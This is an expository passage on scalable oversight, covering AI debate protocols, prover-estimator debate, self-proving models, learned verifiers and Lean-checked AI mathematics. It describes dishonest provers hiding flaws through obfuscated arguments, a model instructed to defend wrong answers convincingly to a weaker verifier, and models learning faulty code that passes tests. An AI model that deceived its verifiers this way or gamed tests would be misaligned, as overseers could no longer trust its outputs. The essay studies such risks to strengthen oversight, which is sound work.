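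A result relativises if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, or black box. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem that IP equals PSPACE does not relativise. Interactive proofs with a single prover do not cover all of PSPACE even when the oracle's answers are random.

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on this problem at the UK AI Security Institute, has argued that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because the verifiers are people, whom we can question but cannot turn into circuits or polynomials. He calls this a heuristic and has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. Someone may find an application that breaks the rule, which he would welcome because methods that do not relativise are often stronger. The rule covers only cases where something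 like a human does the verifying, so it does not apply to a model checker such as iSMC. A result that relativises may still be useless, because an oracle that everyone can query represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the machines' intuition.

### Two provers who compete

In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. The company could have B defend its claim and A attack it, with an employee as the judge.

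The guest-list game, in which the host and a rival take turns adding guests and may never invite two enemies, shows how this helps. Suppose only an old friend of the host knows which people are enemies. One debater claims that the host can guarantee a win and plays as the host, while the other plays as the rival. If a debater adds a forbidden guest, the opponent names the two enemies, and the judge asks the friend about that pair. Either the host or the rival has a winning strategy, and the debater on that side will win by playing it. The judge follows a single game and asks one question, although the full strategy would be far too long to read.

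This is most of the proof that debate covers exactly the questions in PSPACE. One can turn any such question into a game with a limited number of moves and a final position that the judge can score in polynomial time. Conversely, a program can go through every possible debate while storing only the current one, so debate can't decide any question outside PSPACE. The players choose only actual moves, never values such as 10, so the proof works with any oracle.

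In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, which extends debate to NEXP. A debater may question separate copies of its opponent, each of which sees only its own question. When the debaters are language models, this only requires deleting the earlier messages. Suppose B claims that it can divide an enormous number of guests between two rooms so that no two enemies share a room, but the full plan is too long to write down. To refute this, A works out which guests to ask about, finds two enemies whom the copies of B put in the same room, and shows the judge those two answers. If B adapts its plan to each question, A can ask two copies about the same guest and expose the difference.

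When two provers cooperate, the verifier has to choose its questions at random, and a random question would almost never hit one bad pair among billions. In a debate, prover A finds the bad pair. But debate assumes that the provers compete, which is a stronger assumption than that they cannot communicate. The table compares what each class requires with and without an oracle.

| Class of questions | Provers needed without an oracle | Provers that work with any oracle |
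|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One | Two that compete |
| NEXP | Two that cannot communicate | Two that compete, with cross-examination |
| RE | Two that share entangled particles | Two that compete and can point to places in a table of unlimited size |

No real computer could hold the table in the last row.

### Debaters with limited time

All these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the guest-list game, an honest debater may have to search exponentially many continuations to find its next move. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define doubly efficient debate. Like a doubly efficient proof, it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The judge can consult the oracle only a few times, and the honest debater must still win against an opponent with unlimited time.

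Suppose B has followed a procedure of a million steps, some of which call for a human judgement. B states what its memory contained halfway through, and A chooses the half that it believes contains an error. They then divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it, asking a person if necessary. If B's result is wrong, at least one half contains an error in every round, and A can find it by redoing the computation. If the result is right, B can defend any step that A chooses. Cross-examination makes the method even simpler, because B writes out all the steps, A names one, and the judge reads only that step.

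This can work even if A is less powerful than B. B may have found a good plan using far more computing power than A has. If B also writes out a justification, A only has to check it.

People can disagree about the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, which excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw. When B excludes a study, it must estimate how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75 per cent. If A then stops the debate, the judge puts the question to human raters, and B wins if the share who agree is close enough to B's estimate.

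Small errors in these estimates may add up over a long procedure. The theorem therefore depends on a number K that measures how sensitive the result is. If no answer's probability changes by more than 1 percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by at most about K points. The number of human ratings grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For a fixed K, the number of ratings does not grow with the length of the procedure, but it can be very large. The constants printed in the paper give about 20 million ratings when K is 1. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean with different constants, and they advise readers to trust those.)

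A more basic limitation is that B must write out an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. If B has written a large program, it would have to explain how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. A powerful system may also reach correct conclusions in ways that no explanation of feasible length could make clear to people.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

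In a recursive debate, the debaters give details only where they disagree. Suppose B submits a large change to a program, and A objects that one function returns the wrong value. B traces the function's steps, and A disputes a step that calls a software library. B quotes the library's documentation, and A replies that the company has a different version installed. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

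This works if A knows where to object. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem they found when testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument so long and complex that the opponent could hardly find the fatal error in it. Barnes and Christiano called these "obfuscated arguments" and had no solution.

For example, suppose a dishonest B claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A can run a standard test that quickly shows the number has factors without finding them. B divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to pick the right range it would have to know roughly where a factor lies. If A picks a range, B divides it into ten smaller ones, and so on. The smaller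 factor has up to 300 digits, so the debate takes about 300 rounds to reach a single number. If A guesses every time, its chance of ending at that factor is about one in 10<sup>300</sup>. Nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers, and widely used encryption relies on this difficulty.

In this case the judge could run the test. The example represents harder cases, where the debaters have good reason to think a claim is false but cannot explain that reason to a person.

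The limit here is computational, since a debater with unlimited time would find the factors and win. Giving A and B equal computing power does not help, because B can make up its argument with little computation, while A would need an exponential amount to refute it. B does not even need to know where the flaw is. A judge could reject every argument that might hide such a flaw, but would then also reject long arguments that are correct.

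### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in June 2025, no longer requires A to find the flaw. The original theorem contained an error in one of its definitions. Three new co-authors found and corrected it, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the corrected version. If B is the prover and A the estimator, a debate goes as follows:

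1. B answers the question "yes" or "no", and A states the probability that the right answer is "yes". B earns a small reward whose expected size depends on how much probability A gives to B's answer.
2. B says whether A's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. A gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. These probabilities imply a new one for the claim itself.
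4. If the new probability differs from A's earlier one in the direction that B predicted, B gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, B loses.
5. B chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the claim.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. B gains or loses according to how far A's probability was from the person's answer, and in which direction.

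Whatever B gains, A loses. The stakes rise from round to round.

Suppose that B's claim requires ten subclaims all to be true, and that one is false but neither system can tell which. A can say that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. The main claim then has a probability of 0 and each subclaim has a probability of 90 per cent, which is consistent. B chooses a subclaim for a person to judge and predicts that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and B gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and B loses 0.9. B gains nothing on average, so A can defend itself by reporting its uncertainty honestly, even though it can't find the flaw.

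Code review works in a similar way. A reviewer who sees all the logic in one enormous function may be unable to point to a bug but still have good reason to expect one. The author then has to supply tests until the reviewer's doubts are no longer reasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any given prover, some estimator of comparable computing power can limit the prover's average reward to roughly what its share of correct answers earns. In their proof, they start with an estimator that gives every combination the same probability. If the prover could exploit the difference between these probabilities and the truth, they adjust the probabilities to remove the advantage, then repeat. This ends after a limited number of adjustments, so the resulting estimator is not much larger than the prover.

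Nobody could train A this way, because each adjustment uses the correct answers, which the debate is supposed to find. The theorem shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong. The estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. The formula contains the factor q × 2<sup>3q</sup> for q subclaims, which is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten.

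A also needs to know roughly what B knows. In a discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says that if the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. This protocol therefore requires the two models to have equal power, which is an obstacle for a gate that has to predict a program's behaviour.

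### Arguments that depend on every step

An honest B must also be able to win, which requires its argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every probability ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

For example, suppose B claims that most studies of a drug found it effective. Of 60 studies, 40 found that it works and 20 that it does not. The claim fails only if at least ten of the 40 are wrong. Someone who wants to overturn it while casting as little doubt as possible on each study would pick ten of the 40 at random and treat them as wrong. Each of the 40 is then wrong with probability 1/4, and the claim is certainly false, so ρ is 4. A proof in which all ten steps are necessary is less stable. Making one randomly chosen step false ruins the proof, although each step is wrong with probability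 only 1/10, so ρ is 10.

A dishonest estimator can exploit unstable arguments. Suppose that all ten of B's subclaims are true and that its claim needs them all. A can give the same probabilities as in the dishonest case: 0 for the claim and 90 per cent for each subclaim. A's error is 1 on the claim but only 0.1 on each subclaim. If each subclaim depends on ten more, A can give those 99 per cent and still be consistent. After six levels, A's probability is wrong by one in a million, so B can gain only that much when a person judges the claim.

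The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round so that B can recover its earlier losses when A's lie is finally exposed. If an honest B has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, it earns on average at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> of the final stake, where d is the number of levels.

With six levels and ρ set to 2, an honest B can expect at least 1/128 of the final stake if its argument is stable enough for that setting. The ten-step proof is not stable enough, and A can reduce B's reward to a millionth. Setting ρ to 10 would protect the proof, but an honest B would then be sure of only one ten-millionth of the stake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training would need on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> debates before it gave a useful signal. For six levels, that is 64 debates when ρ is 2 and a million when ρ is 10. An argument with ten subclaims at each of six levels has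 only a million claims at the bottom, so with ρ at 10 debate would no longer save anything.

Without enough stability, the protocol stays safe but becomes less useful. A can still defeat false arguments, but it can also defeat some true ones, because A's probabilities are the same in both cases and the protocol can't be used to distinguish them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most claims either rest on many pieces of evidence, like the drug studies, or are mathematical. For mathematical claims, they suggest requiring B to supply a proof that Lean can check.

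Barnes was less optimistic in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She praised the proof but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because it does not solve the original examples. She argued that ignoring suspicious arguments was always a safe option, and that the difficulty was recognising the honest ones among them. That seems right, though the theorem does show which honest arguments can be accepted. All of these results also assume that the human's answer in the last round is correct, so a prover could exploit any systematic bias in the judge.

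### A test with trained models

The theory predicts that B will mostly answer correctly if training reaches an equilibrium in which B commits to a strategy and A gives its best response. In *When Debate Fails*, presented at an AAAI Summer Symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether training reaches this equilibrium.

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover had to defend the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with about a billion parameters. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, using a majority vote over several checks.

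Training ran for up to 100 iterations, each with three debates per claim. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). They used reinforcement learning to update the prover every fifth iteration, so that the estimator could adapt to it between updates.

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its Brier score kept swinging up and down. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it hardly changed from the model it started as. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, even though training the largest for 120 iterations took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the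 estimator gave nearly all of them about 50 per cent. Guan and Hou compare their results with the assumptions of the theory:

| Assumption | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated | Brier score | Large swings and no steady improvement |
| The prover's decompositions are stable | Whether subclaims fit the claim above them | Subclaims drifted off the point |
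| Both models play their best responses | The prover's reward and its change from the original model | Reward near or below zero, and almost no change |
| The judge is reliable | Agreement between repeated judgements | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

The second row does not really measure stability, since every subclaim in a ten-step proof can be relevant and the proof is still unstable.

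Guan and Hou's evidence does not establish their claim that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. The models they tested could not divide a claim into relevant subclaims, so they could not play the debate game. Systems whose work is too hard for people to check would be far more capable. Guan and Hou also kept the debates short to save computing time, and they did not include any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The study shows that rewards modelled on the theory are not enough to teach small models to debate, but it leaves open whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

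### Convincing the judge with a single prover

Even with capable models, debate needs an honest and competent opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that the two systems may differ in ability and that both may lack a reason to tell the truth. They ask when B could convince the company by itself.

In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (the "ROM" is the random oracle model), Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove that no succinct argument can cover all computations that consult a random oracle. This holds even if the verifier may question the prover, and even if it needs protection only from provers with limited computing power.

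Chen and colleagues explain the idea behind the proof with a contract of 10,000 clauses, which is acceptable only if a person would approve every one. B claims that the contract is acceptable, but one clause is bad. Since the oracle's answers follow no pattern, the company can find the bad clause only by asking about it. If it asks about 100 clauses chosen at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of including the bad one. This limit doesn't depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP, because it concerns the number of questions, not the difficulty of a calculation.

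Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the final output. The definition accounts for the possibility that one changed answer may change which questions the oracle receives later. The claim about the drug studies is ε-robust because, with 60 studies, up to nine could be wrong without affecting the majority.

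In the most efficient protocol for robust computations, B records every question and answer and sends the company a short fingerprint of the record. B then uses a succinct argument to prove that the computation, with the recorded answers, gives the claimed output. This proof does not involve the oracle, so the usual cryptographic methods work. The company then picks entries of the record at random, B reveals them, and the company asks a person those questions. The output is correct even if up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, and if more are wrong, the random check will probably find one.

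If up to a fraction ε of the answers can be wrong without changing the output, the company must ask on the order of 1/ε questions, however many the computation involves. When ε is 1 per cent, that is on the order of 100 questions. If 1 per cent of the answers in a record are wrong, checking 100 at random would miss all the errors about 37 per cent of the time, and checking 300 would miss them about 5 per cent of the time.

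This protocol relies on cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a less efficient one that is sound against any prover. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Protocol | Questions to the oracle if 1 per cent of answers may be wrong | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sound if B cannot break the cryptography | 100 | A fixed number of messages |
| Sound against any B | 100 for each layer of questions that depend on earlier answers | The verifier's time grows with the total number of questions |

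They have another protocol that does not require robustness and asks only one question, but it doesn't help with human judgement because its oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. Such an oracle has a value at points like (10, 7, 3), where the human judge had none. One can convert a database into such a polynomial, but the verifier then needs a trustworthy source for the polynomial's values at these points, and each value may depend on the entire database.

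Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural condition for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn is not very reliable. They suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This redundancy protects against scattered mistakes, but not against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose five people assess each of the 10,000 clauses, giving 50,000 answers. To hide the bad clause, B has to falsify only three of the five answers about it, or 0.006 per cent of the total. With one person per clause, B had to falsify one answer in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent, so asking more people makes the computation slightly less robust. If a single bad clause can ruin the contract, B cannot prove that the contract is sound without extensive checking, and the company still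 needs an opponent such as A to find the clause.

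## Language models trained as provers and verifiers

A trained network, unlike the prover in the model checker iSMC, only approximates the behaviour its training rewarded, so it may answer a question correctly and still fail to prove the answer. If the verifier is also a trained network, it may accept false answers.

### A trained prover and a hand-written verifier

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains only the prover. The verifier is an ordinary program that people write for one kind of problem and prove to be sound. The trained network, called a self-proving model, answers a question, and the verifier then sends it queries for a fixed number of rounds before accepting or rejecting the answer.

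Their test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159, the model should answer 53 and send the numbers 1 and −1 as its proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger than 53, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53. The verifier therefore rejects every wrong answer, whatever proof comes with it.

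Nothing in this argument depends on the model, so the verifier is sound against any prover, even one that has read the verifier's code.

Using a trained model as the prover changes the completeness guarantee. In an ordinary interactive proof, some honest prover can convince the verifier of every true answer. A trained model will not match that prover perfectly, and the definition gives no guarantee for a prover that only comes close. Amit and colleagues therefore measure how often the model gives an answer and an acceptable proof on questions drawn at random from a given source. A rate of 96 per cent is an average over that source, so it guarantees nothing about any particular question, and it may fall if the questions come from somewhere else. A failed proof leaves the user without a verified answer but doesn't lead them to accept a wrong one.

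### Teaching a model to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of conversations in which the verifier accepted. If the honest prover is efficient, the developers can run it to produce these records. They can also start with a proof and construct a question to fit it, though the model may then learn quirks of the construction.

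The other method is reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. The model generates its own answers and proofs, and each update makes the ones the verifier accepted more likely. This needs no records from an honest prover, but the model can learn only if the verifier already accepts some of its proofs.

They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

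| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With ordinary transcript learning, the model found the right divisor almost every time but could prove only about 60% of its answers. Adding intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the two numbers in the proof by repeated division, closed most of the gap. The models also proved answers for some pairs of numbers that need more steps than the training examples showed, so they had learned more than copying out the algorithm.

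The run with verifier feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The size of the feedback's benefit is also unclear, because elsewhere the paper gives the final rate as 79.3 per cent and the starting rate as either 40 or 48 per cent.

No theorem predicts these success rates. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning reaches any achievable rate if the quantity it maximises is concave, meaning roughly that it has a single peak. This condition generally doesn't hold for neural networks, and they leave open whether verifier feedback converges.

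The experiment also involves no real interaction, since this verifier reads two numbers and asks no questions. Longer protocols would give a model more chances to make a mistake. For example, a model that answered each sum-check question correctly 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete only about 37 per cent of 100-round proofs.

Developers now widely use a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to train large language models. Amit and colleagues describe this method as an implementation of their feedback method. The soundness guarantee carries over only if someone has proved that the program giving the rewards rejects every wrong answer. Software tests usually have no such proof, so a model may learn to write faulty code that passes them.

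### A verifier that also learns

Nobody can write a sound verifier for a task that has no formal definition of a correct answer. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games, which train the verifier as well as the prover. The prover sends one message, and the verifier then decides. They tested the games only on small models and problems. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained language models in the same game. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate, its solutions became easier for people with limited time to check, and the verifier became harder to fool. Later researchers have added several rounds of questions, extra provers and human verifiers.

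*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that playing Anil's game well does not always produce a valid proof system. In the paper's own version, the verifier can ask questions over several rounds and learns from examples with known answers. It is scored on how often it rejects the true claim it handles worst and how often it accepts the false claim it handles worst. The verifier is trained to lower both error rates, while the prover is rewarded for getting claims accepted whether or not they are true.

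The verifier has to commit to a strategy before the prover chooses its best response. This order corresponds to soundness, because the verifier's strategy has to withstand any prover that follows. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the two form a valid interactive proof exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium of this game. "Valid" here only requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1, but repeating the protocol can reduce the errors because the limits on them hold for every claim.

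Such an equilibrium is hard to find through training because the theorem concerns the claim on which the verifier does worst, while training uses a finite set of examples. If a verifier fails on one claim in a million, a random set of 10,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of including such a claim. Hammond and Adam-Day show that good average performance is enough when a problem is sufficiently regular, for instance when similar inputs always produce similar errors. They also suggest training an adversary to search for the worst claims.

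The verifier must also learn to anticipate how the prover will adapt, which is infeasible to calculate exactly with large networks. The experiments used simpler training methods, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained prover-verifier pairs were valid.

### Two tests of learned verifiers

Hammond and Adam-Day first tried deciding whether two graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, have the same structure. They generated 10,000 graphs with about ten points each and limited the verifier's network so that it could not solve every case alone. After training with a prover, the verifier classified the test cases almost perfectly.

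They attribute this to a simple strategy in which the verifier picks a dot in one diagram and asks the prover for a matching dot in the other. If the prover finds a similar one, the diagrams are probably the same. Anil's protocol can't use this strategy because its verifier sends no questions. Two different diagrams may contain similar dots, so the strategy, unlike the shuffling test, has no proved limit on its errors.

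They also varied the verifier's size. The smallest verifiers failed even with a prover's help, and the largest needed it less. Help made the most difference to verifiers that could not solve the task alone but could learn to use the prover's answers.

The second task was to decide whether a short Python program matches a written description. The experiment used two human solutions to each coding problem, and GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, inserted a subtle bug into one of them. The typical bug changed about seven characters and made the program fail at least one test. GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and both trained for eight rounds on their own successful conversations.

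Every protocol improved somewhat on a verifier trained alone. The two best protocols, one with a single prover and the other with two provers that could not communicate, raised accuracy by about 11 per cent. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by replacing some of its training verdicts with the true ones, its accuracy rose considerably.

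They also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had fewer such cases than the verifier alone, and the correction to the training reduced them further for every protocol. These cases matter more than the average for a safety claim, because repeating the conversation and taking a majority vote doesn't fix them.

### Proving that a learned verifier is sound

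A learned verifier is a fixed program once training ends, so one could in principle prove it sound. The proof would have to show that no message from any prover makes the network accept a false claim. This is as hard in the worst case as proving the neural network safety properties discussed earlier. So if the company trains A to check B and wants a guarantee, it has to certify A. If nobody can define the task formally, the company has no exact statement to prove.

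Another risk of training the prover and verifier together is that the prover, which gains by misleading the verifier, may also become good at deceiving people. Hammond and Adam-Day warn about this and say that nobody should treat their current methods as a guarantee of safety.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

A person or a language model may also make mistakes when carrying out a good check. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) calculate how much of the guarantee remains when a person questions a language model about a fixed claim.

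Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does so. In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake, so its chance of passing one round is at most

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/r, and the person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. The person accepts the claim only when the score reaches 20, to keep the risk of accepting a false one to 5 per cent.

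Freivalds's check of a matrix product, for which q is 1/2, shows what mistakes cost. Suppose the model always answers adequately.

| Checks carried out correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |

A less careful verifier needs only one more check to protect equally well against false claims, but it may reject almost half of the true ones.

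The proof does not require the rounds to be independent, only that the limits q and c hold in each round whatever has happened so far. This matters because a person may grow tired, and a dishonest model can adapt its answers to earlier questions. If the claim is false, the score grows by a factor of 1/r with probability at most r and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it never rises. This limits the chance of accepting a false claim, just as a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20.

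The theorem assumes these limits. For the matrix check, q can be derived mathematically, but c has to hold against every prover, including one that gives accurate answers in a confusing form. An average success rate from a trial doesn't establish this, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested their checks on people.

A valid limit can also be too weak to use. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each round. A schedule that breaks one requirement fails a correct check only 1 per cent of the time. If the organiser does 90 per cent of checks correctly, the schedule must pass 332 checks before it is accepted, whereas checking every requirement once would take 100.

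### Language models in the verifier's place

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second language model acts as the verifier. This model chooses its own questions and doesn't keep a score, so their theorems do not apply. The simulations draw on earlier experiments with the method described in *Trust but Verify* (2026). That paper claims no formal soundness or completeness for the method, because a language model near the limit of its ability may reject good arguments or miss flaws in bad ones.

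The questions came from two difficult multiple-choice sets, GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) and part of Humanity's Last Exam (513 questions). The table shows how many initial answers the verifier accepted without the prover changing them.

| Question set | Prover | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
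| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

Haiku was a useful filter on the first set. On the harder set, it accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong answers and only 25 per cent of its right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check these answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger verifier, accepted a larger share of right answers than wrong ones on the same set, but it still accepted 37 per cent of the wrong ones.

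In another test, they told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions, and Haiku accepted 12. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18. These tests cover only two sets of instructions, but soundness would have to cover every strategy, including those a prover might discover through training against Haiku.

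### From one answer to a whole successor

All these experiments concern single answers: a common divisor, a pair of small diagrams, a short program or a multiple-choice question. But the company is asking about everything B might do. Zhang and colleagues say that their guarantees do not cover claims about how a program behaves on every input.

The theory of self-proving models allows such claims if they lie in PSPACE, but B would first have to learn to prove them. Transcript learning requires examples of accepted proofs, and nobody can yet produce proofs about networks of B's size. Learning from verifier feedback requires B to produce an accepted proof occasionally before training starts, which seems unlikely when the proof must cover all of B's behaviour.

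The company could instead require B to prove each answer and discard any answer whose proof fails. It would not need to certify B as a whole, and a sound hand-written verifier would protect it no matter how B was trained. But each kind of task would need its own verifier and, with current methods, its own trained model. The company also could not get proofs for the contracts, because nobody can write a program that defines a fair clause.

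## Language models that vouch for other models in practice

AI companies publish formal proofs alongside some of their models' mathematical results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, with Lean proofs of many of the results. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, based on ratings by Claude. Readers can rely on a program that only checks proofs to verify the Lean proofs, but to accept Anthropic's estimate they have to trust the judgement of a model much like the one being rated.

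### Proofs that a small program can check

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and warns that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". By August the company could avoid much of that review, because its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with a Lean proof of every result. A Lean file can contain "sorry" in place of an unproved step, but Quartz reported that these files did not.

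The October release was much larger and less complete. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these could contain errors, and it calls the manuscripts raw research data, not polished papers.

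The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the mistake invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributes the discovery to an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on the wrong sign, because some later step would not have followed.

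No logical limit prevents OpenAI from formalising the other results. Lean's axioms are strong enough for nearly all published mathematics, so a correct proof on paper almost always has a formal counterpart. But someone has to write it, including every step a specialist would skip and any background theory missing from Lean's library. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. That extra time is about a fifth of the search time, so formalising a proof looks manageable for a company that can already run such searches. Formalisation may take much longer relative to the search in areas that Lean's library covers poorly.

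When a result has no formal proof, mathematicians have to check it themselves. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

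Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Some of these might be impossible to settle from Lean's axioms, but a failed search is no evidence of that, since the model may have missed a proof that exists.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what the paper claims. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when the true answer would be negative, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may write a formula that looks like the intended theorem but is easier to prove, or even false. A person therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. The work this takes depends on the length of the statement, not of the proof, so it can be feasible even when the proof is far too long to read.

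Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. If both are right, the theorem is probably correct, but the formal check does not support the paper's argument.

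The maintainers of lean-eval, a public benchmark on the Lean website, carefully review each new problem before adding it, and a program verifies the submitted solutions. This is a sensible division of work, but this summer's kernel bugs, which let false proofs through, show that the program can't be assumed to be reliable.

None of this helps if the company withholds the proof. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework for describing particles and forces, has a sound mathematical foundation. The Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders cannot check the proof and have to rely on the company's claim.

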